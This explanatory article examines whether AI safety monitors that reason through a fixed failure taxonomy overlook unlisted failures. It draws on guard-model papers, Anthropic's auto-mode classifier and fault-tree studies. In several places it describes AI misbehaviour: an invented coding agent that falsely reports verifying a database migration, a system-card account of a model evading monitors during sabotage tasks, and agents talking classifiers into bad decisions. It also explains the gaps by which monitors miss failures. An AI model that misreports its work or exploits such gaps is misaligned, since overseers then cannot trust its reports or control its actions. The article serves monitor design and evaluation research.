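# Does structuring a monitor's reasoning around a fixed failure taxonomy blind it to novel failures?

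## What is a taxonomy-structured monitor, and what counts as a novel failure?

In AI safety, a monitor is a model that reads another AI system's inputs, reasoning, actions or outputs and flags failures. Many monitors use a failure taxonomy, which is a fixed list of failure or harm categories, each with a name and definition. Some must check every category in turn before giving a verdict, which is called taxonomy-structured reasoning here. Having clear definitions to check against should help a monitor catch the listed failures, but it may never consider a failure that isn't on the list.

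### What goes in and what comes out

Most current monitors are large language models following written instructions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes a common kind that reads an agent's chain of thought (the step-by-step text a model writes before its answer) along with other relevant information, and flags whatever looks suspicious or harmful. The developer can then block the flagged output, replace it with a safer action or send it for closer review.

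A monitor's output can be very brief. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the monitor a task request and a model's solution or record of steps, and asks only for a yes or no. In a second format, the monitor must also quote the passage that shows the misbehavior. A guard model is a monitor trained to classify prompts or responses as safe or unsafe under a written policy. It usually returns the verdict and, for unsafe text, the type of violation.

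Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, includes a widely used monitor. In its "auto mode", a classifier replaces the human who would otherwise approve each risky command. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls (the commands it sends to other software), then allows or blocks each call before it runs. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026 (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Users had been approving 97% of the approval prompts that auto mode replaces.

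In an invented example, a company asks a coding agent to move its customer records from an old database to a new one and verify the result. The agent writes a migration script, runs it, and reports that it has verified the data, though it ran no checks. A monitor reads the whole transcript, looking for three kinds of failure: destructive actions, credential misuse and test tampering. The agent's failure was a false statement about its own work, which isn't on the monitor's list.

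A monitor can also miss this failure, whatever its list contains, because the evidence isn't in its input. Anthropic strips the agent's prose out of what its classifier reads so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into a bad decision. The sentence "I verified the data" would never reach the classifier, so adding a rule against false reports would change nothing. A miss can be blamed on the taxonomy only if the input contained evidence of the failure.

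### Where the lists come from

Some lists start from policy. MLCommons, a nonprofit association that develops AI benchmarks, maintains one of the best known. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) describes a first version, whose test prompts took ten weeks to write and review, and notes that the taxonomy will need frequent updating. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) presents version 1.0, which has twelve hazard categories, including violent crimes, indiscriminate weapons, privacy, defamation, hate and specialized advice. An open working group made such design choices by consensus. Each category distinguishes acceptable from unacceptable responses. For instance, a chatbot may describe violent crime but may not enable, encourage or endorse it.

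A policy list records what a group of people agreed to forbid, and they may leave things out on purpose. Ghosh and colleagues present theirs as a minimum that stricter developers will exceed. They also tell human annotators to judge responses strictly by the policy, whatever their personal views, so an annotator who sees a harmful response outside all twelve categories should mark it as nonviolating. This is sensible for a benchmark, which needs consistent labels, but a guard model trained on those labels learns to classify unlisted harms as nonviolating.

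Other taxonomies are built from observed failures. MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, covers teams of language-model agents that work on a task together. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) derives it from 150 traces (full logs of a run) of five such systems. Six experts read the traces without a prepared list, wrote down the failures they found, compared and grouped their notes, and continued until further traces yielded no new failure modes, a point called saturation. Three annotators then labelled small batches of traces independently, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions until their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). The final taxonomy has fourteen failure modes in three groups: system design, misalignment between agents, and task verification.

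In *AGENTRX*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) derived nine failure categories in a similar way. Their annotators marked every failure in a run with a short description tied to the log (open coding), then picked out the first failure from which the agent never recovered. They merged related descriptions into categories until no new categories emerged, then froze the definitions. The nine categories include invalid tool calls, misread tool output, failure to follow the plan and system faults. A team can build a taxonomy from its own system's traces in much the same way.

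Both lists include the migration agent's failure. MAST has a mode called "no or incomplete verification", and AgentRx has "invention of new information", which covers claims that no input or tool output supports. This failure is missing from the three-item list but appears on both published lists under different names, so whether a failure is unlisted depends on which list the monitor uses.

A failure taxonomy that is saturated for the traces people read can still be incomplete for systems of another design. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies teams in which each agent keeps private information and may answer to a different person or organization. Its taxonomy includes several failure modes with no counterpart in MAST, such as a capability in one agent that the others never discover. It omits MAST modes such as repeated steps and lost conversation history, because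 those modes assume a process that all the agents share.

Cemri and colleagues say they do not claim that their list covers every failure. They tested the finished list on two further systems and got a kappa of 0.79, which shows that people apply the names consistently but not that the list is complete. Barke and colleagues also tested their frozen list, by labelling 45 runs from other datasets. Their rules give the decisive failure in each run exactly one of the nine labels, so a failure that fitted none of them well would tend to get the nearest one.

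### Prompt, training data and reasoning

A list can enter a monitor at three points, and people often run them together.

The simplest way to give a monitor a taxonomy is to put the category names, perhaps with definitions, in the prompt it reads each time. Anthropic's classifier prompt contains more than twenty block rules in four groups: destroying or leaking data, weakening security, crossing trust boundaries, and bypassing review. Whoever controls the prompt can edit the list quickly, and Anthropic has since added rules on where secrets and confidential data may go. *AgentAtlas* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) isolates the effect of listing labels in the prompt. It gives eight models the same 1,342 test items twice, once with a closed menu of labels and once with a request for a diagnosis in the model's own words, which the paper then maps back to the menu.

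The list can also determine which examples the monitor learns from. *Llama Guard* (2023) describes an early guard model trained on prompts and responses that expert red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) labelled using the categories of a safety taxonomy. Users can adapt the trained model by putting a different set of categories in the prompt, so it may be trained on one list and prompted with another. Deleting a category from the prompt does not remove what the model learned about it in training, and adding a new category does not supply the missing training examples.

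A taxonomy can also structure how the monitor reasons. Barke and colleagues turn each of their nine categories into a few yes/no questions and give this checklist to the language model that judges the run. Anthropic's template has the monitor compare the action with the block rules, then apply the exceptions, then consider what the user intended. But a monitor with a list in its prompt may still reason freely, or not reason at all. The first stage of Anthropic's classifier answers with a single token and no reasoning. The second stage, which runs only on what the first flagged, gets the same rules with a different final instruction and reasons before it answers.

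Suppose the monitor in the migration example passes the false report. If the prompt is at fault, adding a line to it may fix the problem. If the training data is at fault, perhaps because it contained no dishonest status reports labeled "unsafe", an extra line may not be enough. If the prescribed reasoning is at fault, the monitor might have caught the failure by first describing in its own words what the agent did. An experiment that changes two of these at once cannot show which one was responsible.

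### New variants, unlisted failures and wrong names

A novel failure can be either a new variant or an unlisted failure. A new variant is an unfamiliar form of a failure whose category is in the monitor's taxonomy. For example, the coding agent might leave every test file untouched but edit a configuration file so that the test runner skips the failing tests. Whoever defined "test tampering" may not have thought of this trick, but the definition clearly covers it. An unlisted failure, such as the false report, is a real failure that fits no category in the taxonomy.

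Whether a failure counts as a new variant of a listed category or as an unlisted failure depends on how the categories are worded. If the third category had been "misrepresenting test results or other checks", the false report would be a new variant. Broader categories therefore leave fewer failures unlisted on paper, but their definitions are vaguer. Experimenters get around this problem by removing a whole category from the prompt or the training data and then testing the monitor on it. The held-out category is an imperfect substitute for an unlisted failure, because somebody had already thought of it and defined it, and the underlying model's original training data may well have included descriptions of it.

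Many misses involve no novelty of either sort, because the failure's category is on the list but the monitor misjudges the case. When Anthropic's staff reviewed dangerous commands that their classifier had let through, they found that in most cases it had recognized the danger, such as a force-push or a deletion, but had misjudged whether the user had agreed to it.

A monitor can also get an unlisted failure wrong in two ways. It may pass the false report as harmless, and the company then starts using a database that nobody has checked. Or it may flag the report as test tampering, which is force-fitting: assigning an unlisted failure to the nearest listed category. The second error is much less harmful because an engineer gets an alert. After finding the tests intact, the engineer may read far enough to notice that there was no verification, or may close the alert as a mistake. A system that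 automatically routes or answers alerts by category would do worse, since it would apply a remedy for tampering that never happened.

People also force failures into categories that don't fit, and they disagree about what the categories mean. This limits how far a score for naming failures correctly can be trusted. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), one observed failure, in which a team of agents anchored on a midpoint to reach consensus, does not map cleanly onto any MAST mode. The paper assigns it to the closest, FM-2.4, which it describes as agents drifting into different interpretations of the same target, but MAST defines FM-2.4 as withholding information. Mazaheri and Mazaheri likewise attribute nine categories to AgentRx, including looping and unsafe trust of external content, that are not the nine Barke and colleagues define.

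Detection and naming therefore need separate scores. The *Llama Guard* data allows both scores because each item has a safe/unsafe label and a category label. Ghosh and colleagues ask only for detection, so their annotators decide whether a response is unacceptable under any category but don't have to say which.

### Misses, false alarms and fair comparisons

Suppose a monitor reads 1,000 transcripts, of which 100 contain a real failure.

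| | Monitor flags | Monitor passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failure | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The miss rate is the share of real failures that the monitor does not flag, here 20/100 or 20%. Recall is one minus the miss rate, or 80%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags, here 45/900 or 5%. Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 80/125 or 64%. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.71.

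Precision depends heavily on how common failures are. If only 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain a failure, the same monitor still catches 80, but it also flags 5% of the 9,900 harmless transcripts. Those 495 false alarms reduce its precision to 14%. Accuracy, by contrast, can be misleadingly high when failures are rare. When Cemri and colleagues had a language model label traces with MAST modes, it reached 94% accuracy with a recall of 77%. Most modes are absent from most traces, so a labeller can be right very often by marking modes absent.

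All of these totals can hide how often the monitor misses novel failures. Suppose 90 of the 100 failures in the table fit the monitor's list and 10 do not, and the monitor catches 79 of the listed failures and 1 of the unlisted ones. It misses 20% of failures overall, but 12% of the listed ones and 90% of the unlisted ones. If the people who labelled the test set used the same taxonomy as the monitor, we can't calculate these separate rates. They will have labelled the unlisted failures as harmless or put them under some other name, and the monitor will get credit for passing them.

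Many monitors can return a score instead of a yes or no, and the developer chooses the threshold for flagging a case. A lower threshold catches more failures but raises more false alarms. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes this tradeoff across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Its practical weakness is that it gives weight to thresholds nobody would use, such as one that flags half of all harmless work.

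A miss rate means little without a false-alarm rate, since a monitor that flags everything misses nothing. The fast first stage of Anthropic's two-stage classifier missed 6.6% of a set of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, while the full pipeline missed 17%. But the first stage also wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions, compared with only 0.4% for the full pipeline. These figures therefore don't show that careful reasoning made the classifier worse, because we don't know which would catch more if both raised equally many false alarms. Yang and colleagues found the same trade-off between misses and false alarms across most of the 22 models they tested.

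The fair method is to set each monitor's threshold so that both flag the same share of harmless cases, say 1%, and then compare their miss rates. If a monitor answers only yes or no, researchers can vary the strictness of its instructions, or draw a conclusion only when one monitor has both a lower false-alarm rate and a lower miss rate.

This precaution is more necessary than usual with taxonomies because they can change how often the monitor flags anything. If a prompt defines twenty failures, a transcript has twenty ways to resemble one, so the monitor may flag more transcripts, including harmless ones. Its recall on unlisted failures would rise, though it would give them the wrong names, and the taxonomy would appear to have made it better at telling failures from normal behavior. A narrowly worded taxonomy can instead make the monitor flag fewer transcripts, which reduces false alarms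 but misses more failures. The monitor would then look blind to novel failures, even though a lower threshold might be enough to catch them.

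## How is a monitor taught to reason through a taxonomy, and what does it gain?

A strong language model can reason through a taxonomy if prompted to, but running one on every message is slow and expensive, so developers often train a small guard model to imitate a strong one. The strong model, or teacher, writes rationales (justifications of a verdict) for many examples, and the small model, or student, learns from them.

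### From teacher to student

In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) started with four public datasets of prompts and responses that people had labelled. They gave GPT-4o each example with its correct labels and asked for the reasoning that led from one to the other, in the smallest possible steps. This produced about 127,000 examples with 460,000 reasoning steps. In *THINKGUARD*, Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) did much the same with BeaverTails, a dataset that sorts harmful responses into a fixed set of harm categories. Their teacher models, GPT-4o and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, returned a verdict, the violated categories and an explanation.

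A teacher model that is given the answer will usually end on it, but may have to invent a reason. Wen and colleagues print one output in which the DeepSeek model tries to explain why advice on dodging a subway fare counts as "violence, aiding and abetting, incitement". The model first identifies fare evasion as a form of theft, which has its own category, and then suggests that fare evasion might lead to a confrontation. A student model trained on rationales like this one could learn to force-fit cases by stretching a category until they fit.

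Developers then filter what the teacher wrote. In *DT-Guard*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) had a teacher relabel 1.9 million examples and compared its safety verdicts with the original ones. They kept an example if the two verdicts agreed. Otherwise, the teacher tried three more times. Human experts checked the cases where all three attempts gave the same new verdict, and the cases where the attempts split went into a "Borderline" class. About 58% of the examples remained. But the filter compares only verdicts, so a rationale that reaches the right verdict through the wrong category can pass.

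*YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes how Alibaba used a second, more capable model to check its guard model's rationales for accuracy and coherence. The developers noticed that relabelling everything under a single taxonomy turned some examples from unsafe to safe, or the reverse, and they discarded some of these. Discarding them makes the labels more consistent but may also remove examples that would have helped with unlisted failures. If one dataset's policy covers a harm and the new taxonomy omits it, examples of that harm are likely to flip from unsafe to safe.

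In the next step, fine-tuning, the student learns to reproduce the teacher's text. Liu, Gao and colleagues minimize

−log P(R, Y | I, X, S)

where X is the user's prompt, S the response, I the instruction to the guard model, R the rationale and Y the correct verdicts. In words, the student becomes more likely to write this rationale and then these verdicts when it reads this conversation. Training on labels alone leaves out R.

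After fine-tuning, the student may also be trained with reinforcement learning or a similar method. Liu, Gao and colleagues use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer over another. The student answers each training example several times, and they keep the examples it sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. They then train it to prefer a right answer, with its reasoning, over a wrong one. They weight each example between 0.8 and 1.2, giving more weight to those the student got wrong more often. Liu, Miao and colleagues also use DPO, but they first fine-tune the student further on the teacher's reasoning for examples it got wrong on all three tries, because it produced no right answer to prefer.

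In both recipes, an answer counts as correct if its verdict is correct, so preference training does not discourage a rationale that names the wrong harm but reaches the correct verdict.

### Gains over training on labels alone

GuardReasoner and ThinkGuard each have a control model trained on labels without rationales. The table gives F1 scores, in percent, for the 8-billion-parameter versions.

| Test | Labels only | Labels and rationales |
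|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner: harmful prompts | 66.1 | 81.1 |
| GuardReasoner: harmful responses | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| GuardReasoner: refusals | 56.6 | 90.1 |
| ThinkGuard: BeaverTails | 83.7 | 82.3 |
| ThinkGuard: Toxic Chat | 56.0 | 63.5 |
| ThinkGuard: OpenAI Moderation | 75.6 | 75.4 |
| ThinkGuard: WildGuardMix | 73.8 | 78.7 |

GuardReasoner averages 84.0% over its three tasks, compared with 67.5% for a control trained only on labels, but much of this gap comes from that control being weak. When Liu, Gao and colleagues trained a label-only model on just one of the four datasets, it scored 78.9%, about five points below GuardReasoner. Adding the other three datasets made it much worse, mainly at recognizing when a model had refused a request. On harmful responses, where the weaker control did not have this problem, rationales add only 1.2 points. The preference training contributes little,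 since the model already scored 83.3% before it.

ThinkGuard's gain is smaller but easier to interpret. Wen and colleagues started from Llama Guard 3, a later version of the guard model discussed above, which averaged 64.4% on the four benchmarks. Training it on labels raised the average to 72.3%, and adding rationales raised it to 74.8%. The improvement came on Toxic Chat and WildGuardMix, while the score on BeaverTails, the source of the training data, fell slightly. Perhaps rationales help more with unfamiliar data, though an unfamiliar prompt can still belong to a familiar category. The scores also reflect more than detection, because a model that names categories gets credit for an unsafe case only if it picks the right category too.

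Reasoning slows a monitor down. GuardReasoner writes about 260 tokens per query and takes 36 milliseconds, while the label-only model writes 17 tokens and takes 14 milliseconds. Liu, Miao and colleagues tried to avoid this delay by training a model on rationales and then having it answer without writing any. Average F1 over 17 benchmarks was 85.6% with no rationales in training, but fell to 82.8% with rationales for every example, probably because the model had learned to depend on reasoning that it could no longer write out. Giving rationales for all the borderline examples and half of the rest brought the score to 86.0%, and the later training stages, which concentrated on hard examples, raised it to 87.8%.

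A taxonomy can also help a monitor that has had no special training. In *Beyond Content Safety*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built the Reasoning Safety Monitor, which reads a model's chain of thought one step at a time and interrupts it at the first faulty step. The monitor is an ordinary language model whose prompt defines six types of error: misinterpretation, logical fallacy, calculation error, reasoning loop, goal deviation and premature conclusion. They compared this prompt with one that asks only whether the step contains any errors, using 600 faulty chains of thought.

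| Model used as monitor | Right step found, plain prompt | Right step found, with taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55% | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 59% | 92% |
| GPT-5.5 | 73% | 90% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 89% | 90% |

These are large gains for three of the four models. But the prompts differ in two ways, since the longer one lists the errors and also requires the monitor to name one. The monitor also has to stop at exactly the right step, so the plain version could have lost points by missing errors or by stopping too early. Wang and colleagues report false-alarm rates for the full monitor (2% and 6% of correct chains on two test sets) but not for the plain one. Every error in the test belonged to one of the six listed types, so the test measured gains only on listed failures.

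### Consistent labels, audits and routing

Shared definitions help people agree. Three PhD students used the six definitions to label 2,429 chains of thought, and their agreement on the type of error reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.86 (a measure of agreement among more than two raters). Without a shared list, one might have written "lost the thread" and another "irrelevant digression" for the same fault, which would have made it hard to count how often the fault occurred.

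A named category and a rationale also make a verdict easier to audit. The Reasoning Safety Monitor must quote the faulty passage and explain the error in at most 50 words, so a reviewer can check the claim against the text. Liu, Gao and colleagues used GuardReasoner's explanations to look for mistakes in the benchmarks. Three people reviewed cases where the model's prediction differed from the official label, and after their corrections its average F1 rose from 84% to 91%. Some of the official labels were surely wrong, but the increase probably overstates how often the model had been right, because the reviewers looked only at cases that had counted against it and read its prediction and explanation before deciding.

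Categories also let a developer handle each kind of alert differently. YuFeng-XGuard has a separate threshold for each category, so an operator could block suspected malware on weak evidence and rude language only on strong evidence. Operators can add categories in the prompt. In a test with new rules for an online shop, *YuFeng-XGuard* reports an F1 of 91%, about the same as a general model of equal size that reasons at length before answering.

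The mix of categories can even suggest a cause. Wang and colleagues found that 92% of the errors in BadChain, an attack that plants corrupted worked examples in a prompt, were goal deviations. A sudden run of goal deviations would therefore be a good reason to inspect the prompt. Misclassifying a risk matters more when the agent itself acts on the classification. In *EMBGuard* (2026), which covers monitors for robots and other embodied agents, the agent receives the type of risk and uses it to choose its next action.

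### Verdict first or category first

Guard models differ in the order of their answers, and the order may affect what happens to an unlisted failure.

ThinkGuard gives its verdict first, then the category if the verdict is "unsafe", then the explanation. EMBGuard's monitor likewise gives a risk type only for a step it has judged risky. Since ThinkGuard's explanation comes last, a user in a hurry can skip it. It also cannot change the verdict, so any benefit to the verdicts from explanations must have come through training.

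Wen and colleagues also trained a version that explains before it classifies. With 15,000 training examples, its accuracy was 78.1%, compared with 81.2% for the usual order, and its macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each category) was 69.3%, compared with 76.4%. With 9,000 examples, explaining first gave a slightly higher F1 but lower accuracy and macro F1.

GuardReasoner reasons first and then answers "harmful" or "unharmful", without naming a category. Liu, Gao and colleagues argue that this frees it from fixed categories because its reasoning can describe a harm in any words, and they give one example. Its reasoning is therefore less tied to a taxonomy than that of the others, although some of its training labels come from datasets with their own taxonomies.

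DT-Guard first classifies the intent as normal, risky or attack, then picks a risk category, and only then gives a verdict of safe, unsafe or borderline. The same sensitive topic can come up in an innocent question and in a malicious one, so the model is meant to identify the purpose before it judges the content. Its nine categories include "Others", which can hold a failure that the taxonomy doesn't list, though Liu, Miao and colleagues describe that category as sparse in the training data.

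The first token YuFeng-XGuard generates stands for a category, and a simple rule turns that token's probability into a verdict.

The Reasoning Safety Monitor returns a true-or-false flag, then one of six error codes or NO_ERROR. It is instructed to determine whether the step contains any of the six listed errors, so in effect the flag covers only those errors, and its prompt has no "other" code. A monitor that followed its instructions exactly would have to return NO_ERROR for a seventh kind of error.

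Wang and colleagues considered whether their list was complete, and let the people who labelled the 2,429 chains choose "Other error type". None of them ever did. This is decent evidence that the list covers the errors in those chains, which came mostly from arithmetic, logic, coding and question-answering tasks. It is weaker evidence for other systems, because "logical fallacy" and "goal deviation" are broad enough to include many different errors, and the annotators had studied the six definitions before they started. Wang and colleagues also deliberately exclude chains of thought that are perfectly logical but lead to something harmful, which they leave to other safeguards.

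AI companies use such monitors on their own products. OpenAI has used a reasoning monitor that assigns a response to a category in a threat taxonomy, and the category determines whether the user may see the response. How this category-first design treats unlisted threats depends on what happens to a response that fits no category.

According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra (2026), the company also runs misalignment monitoring on all of the model's tool-using work in external deployment, which takes significant computing power. The model was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, and in adversarial tests it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. A longer list of failures can't make up for missing evidence, as with the prose that Anthropic strips out. Offline detection may still catch a miss later, since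 OpenAI uses it alongside the model's own refusals and real-time classifiers in its safeguards against cyber abuse.

### Where an unlisted failure can get lost

In the earlier example, a coding agent moved customer records and falsely reported that it had verified them. The monitor's list contains destructive actions, credential misuse and test tampering. In this version, the monitor can read the agent's report.

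A verdict-first monitor first decides whether anything went wrong. It may detect that the agent never ran a check and output "unsafe". It then has to name a category and picks the nearest one, test tampering. That category is wrong, but the "unsafe" verdict still alerts an engineer.

A category-first monitor goes through the list and finds that the agent deleted nothing it should have kept, used only the credentials it was given, and left the tests alone. No category matches, so the monitor outputs "safe". It may have correctly described everything the agent did without ever assessing whether the agent's report was true. With DT-Guard's order, the monitor could miss the failure even earlier, because an agent that reports a finished job appears to have normal intent.

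This is the proposed mechanism of blindness: the monitor reads "no category matches" as "safe".

The order can matter even if two monitors weigh the evidence identically. Suppose that each gives these probabilities for the migration transcript:

| Option | Probability |
|---|---|
| No failure | 40% |
| Test tampering | 30% |
| Destructive action | 20% |
| Credential misuse | 10% |

A verdict-first monitor compares 40% for "safe" with a total of 60% for "unsafe" and flags the transcript, while a category-first monitor picks the single likeliest option, "no failure", and passes it. Unlisted failures should be especially likely to be missed this way, because they often resemble several categories slightly and none closely.

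YuFeng-XGuard's rule has a similar gap. It classifies a text as unsafe if the probability of the predicted category reaches that category's threshold, and safe otherwise. In its tests, the threshold for responses was 0.8. If the model assigned a response a 70% probability for one harmful category and 25% for another, the rule would classify it as safe, even though the total predicted probability of harm was 95%.

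Training can teach the same inference. When annotators mark unlisted harms as nonviolating, as the MLCommons rules require, the teacher has to write a rationale for "safe", and the obvious one is that no category applies. The student then trains on many examples of that argument, each followed by the correct answer. A verdict-first model would learn from the same labels, so putting the verdict first might not be enough to protect it.

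Developers may also discourage a teacher from using categories outside the list. In one BeaverTails conversation, a user asks where to buy a slave and the chatbot suggests slave traders and auctions. GPT-4o judged this unsafe and labelled it "Child Abuse", a BeaverTails category, and "Human Trafficking", which isn't one. "Human Trafficking" is the better description, yet Wen and colleagues treat it as a misclassification that adds noise. That makes sense if the goal is to match the dataset's labels, but a student that learns to use only those labels may also learn not to look for harms they don't cover.

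This mechanism is still a hypothesis. A capable model might notice the false report while checking the list and flag it under the nearest heading, or it might have missed the report even without a list. If the hypothesis is right, a monitor should miss more unlisted failures when it has to choose a category before giving a verdict, and fewer when its list includes "other", with the false-alarm rate held equal in each comparison. Its rationales for the missed cases should also tend to end with a statement that nothing on the list applied. ThinkGuard compared different output orders, but its results don't settle whether the hypothesis is right, because it moved the explanation as well as the category and scored the models on categories they had trained on.

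## Does naming failure types change what models and people find?

If a monitor treats "no category matches" as "safe", then taking a failure type off its list should make it miss that type more often. The simplest test is to change only the prompt. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) ran part of this test by giving a judge model the same pieces of reasoning under three prompts.

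### One judge, three prompts

The reasoning came from GPT-4V, which explained step by step whether an action shown in an image was morally acceptable. Park and colleagues checked that these chains of thought were sound, then planted one error in each. They created omissions by removing a step that the verdict depended on, contradictions by rewriting a step to conflict with an earlier one, and hallucinations by adding a detail that neither the image nor its caption supported.

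With the generic prompt, the judge only had to decide whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. The taxonomy prompt defined the three error types, and the judge had to identify which, if any, was present. The omission-targeted prompt added an instruction to check whether a premise necessary for the verdict was missing.

| | Generic | Taxonomy | Omission-targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
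| Omissions caught | 31% | 79% | 90% |
| Contradictions caught | 75% | 98% | 82% |
| Hallucinations caught | 82% | 99% | 80% |
| Clean chains wrongly flagged | 20% | 20% | 50% |

Suppose the judge reads 100 flawed chains (40 with omissions, 30 with contradictions and 30 with hallucinations) and 100 clean ones. With the generic prompt, it catches 0.31 × 40 + 0.75 × 30 + 0.82 × 30, or about 60, of the flawed chains. It catches about 91 with the taxonomy prompt and about 85 with the targeted one. It raises 20 false alarms with the generic prompt, 20 with the taxonomy prompt and 50 with the targeted prompt, so its precision is 75%, 82% and 63%, respectively.

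The taxonomy prompt catches more errors than the generic one at the same false-alarm rate, so the judge didn't gain simply by flagging more. About 19 of the 31 extra catches are omissions. Perhaps the definition made the judge look for missing steps. It may also just have clarified that a missing step counts as an error, which the phrase "factual or logical error" leaves unclear when every sentence in the chain is true. Similarly, to catch the coding agent that skipped its database check, a monitor has to notice that something is absent from the log.

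These figures probably overstate how well the taxonomy prompt works, because Park and colleagues used a judge with the same taxonomy to build the test. If that judge couldn't find the planted error, they regenerated the flawed chain. They also replaced clean chains that failed the judge's screening. The test therefore contains fewer of the cases that a taxonomy-prompted judge gets wrong. Two human annotators confirmed the planted error in 95.8% of a sample of 120, which shows that the errors were real, but the screening may already have removed the harder cases.

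With the targeted prompt, the judge catches 16 points fewer of the contradictions and 19 points fewer of the hallucinations than with the taxonomy prompt. Park and colleagues suggest that the judge over-applies the category it has been told to look for. Compared with the generic prompt, the targeted prompt leads the judge to catch 7 points more of the contradictions and 2 points fewer of the hallucinations. This comparison overstates how well the targeted prompt works, because with it the judge also flags half of all clean chains. If any flag counts as a catch, a judge that flagged chains at that rate would catch about half of the hallucinations even if it could not recognize them at all.

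Asking a judge the same question again helps less than telling it what to look for. In a separate check, Park and colleagues ran a detection task five times on each of 50 chains per error type. The model identified omissions in 28.4% of calls. If its misses had been independent and every omission equally hard, it would have found 81% of the omissions at least once in five tries (1 − 0.716⁵). It found only 42%, so its misses were concentrated in particular chains.

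None of this tests blindness to unlisted errors, because the taxonomy prompt defined every error type in the test. An experiment that did would delete the definition of hallucination from the prompt, keep the hallucinated chains in the test, and hold false alarms at 20%. If the judge then caught clearly fewer than the 82% it caught with no list, the list would have made it worse at finding an unlisted error; if it caught about 82%, the list would merely have failed to help. Yang and colleagues used AutoMonitor-Bench to study a related question about training data, but their study cannot isolate the effect of the prompt.

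Park and colleagues recognize that what a judge catches depends partly on whether its operator already suspects that type of error, and that the errors most in need of catching are "precisely those the operator has not anticipated".

### Leaving branches off a fault tree

Psychologists have tested how naming failure types affects people by using fault trees, diagrams that sort the ways a system could fail into branches. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault trees*, studied how people's judgments change when some branches are missing.

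Their best-known tree covers the reasons a car might not start. Its branches are the battery, the starting system, the ignition system, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems". People estimated how many of 100 imagined cases of a car not starting belonged on each branch. Another group did the same with a tree that lacked three of the main branches. The causes on those branches were still possible, so the second group should have counted them under "all other problems".

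As an invented example, suppose people with the full tree put 45 cases on the three branches that the pruned tree omits and 10 under "all other problems". People with the pruned tree should then put 55 under "all other problems". If they put only 20 there, they have in effect moved 35 cases to the remaining branches. The real participants made this kind of mistake, and Fischhoff and colleagues concluded that people were "quite insensitive to what had been left out". They also found that splitting one branch into two made people think it more important. If monitors behave similarly, they would give a harm more weight when the policy happens to split it into more categories.

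Expertise reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate than those who knew less, but they still didn't fully adjust for the missing branches.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations:

- **Availability:** the omitted causes don't come to mind unless something prompts them.
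- **Ambiguity:** people aren't sure where a cause belongs, so they may put it on one of the remaining branches.
- **Credibility:** people assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important.

The researchers varied how credible the fault tree's cover story was, and separately examined which causes people could generate and how they sorted them. Availability, or how easily causes came to mind, was a broad problem, and ambiguity about where causes belonged sometimes added to it.

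In the migration example, the three explanations would respectively mean that the monitor might never think of a false report, might file it under test tampering, or might treat the company's three-item list as complete. Each problem has a different remedy. If the problem is mainly availability, adding "other" to the list may do little on its own, since the pruned tree already had a branch for other problems and people underused it.

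In the fault-tree experiments, though, people estimated how common different causes were and did not inspect a car. A mechanic who underestimates how many cases fall under "other" may still notice a broken ignition wire when looking straight at it. To learn whether a list of causes makes people overlook unlisted ones, we need studies in which people search for real faults.

### Narrow instructions for software inspectors

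Porter, Votta and Basili (1995), in *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*, compared three ways of searching a software specification for faults, using 48 graduate students in teams of three. Porter and Votta then repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies, in a paper of the same title. The teams inspected specifications for a water-level monitor and a car's cruise control, which had 42 and 26 known faults respectively. These faults were either in the original documents or accidentally introduced when the experimenters adapted them.

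Every reviewer received a taxonomy of eight fault types, such as missing functionality, ambiguous information and inconsistent information. Ad hoc reviewers got only the taxonomy, while checklist reviewers also got detailed questions about these types, drawn from industrial checklists. Scenario reviewers each got a procedure for finding one class of fault: data type inconsistencies, incorrect functionality, or missing and ambiguous functionality. The reviewers searched alone for up to two hours and then met as a team to pool their findings.

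The table gives the average share of known faults that teams reported.

| Method | Students, water level | Students, cruise control | Professionals, water level | Professionals, cruise control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc | 43% | 31% | 24% | 27% |
| Checklist | 41% | 24% | 17% | 15% |
| Scenarios | 57% | 45% | 43% | 33% |

Students did about as well without the checklist as with it, and professionals did significantly better without it, though each of the professional averages comes from only two inspections. Scenarios gave the best results on both documents in both groups, even though the three scenarios together addressed only about half of the faults the checklist covered, by Porter and Votta's estimate.

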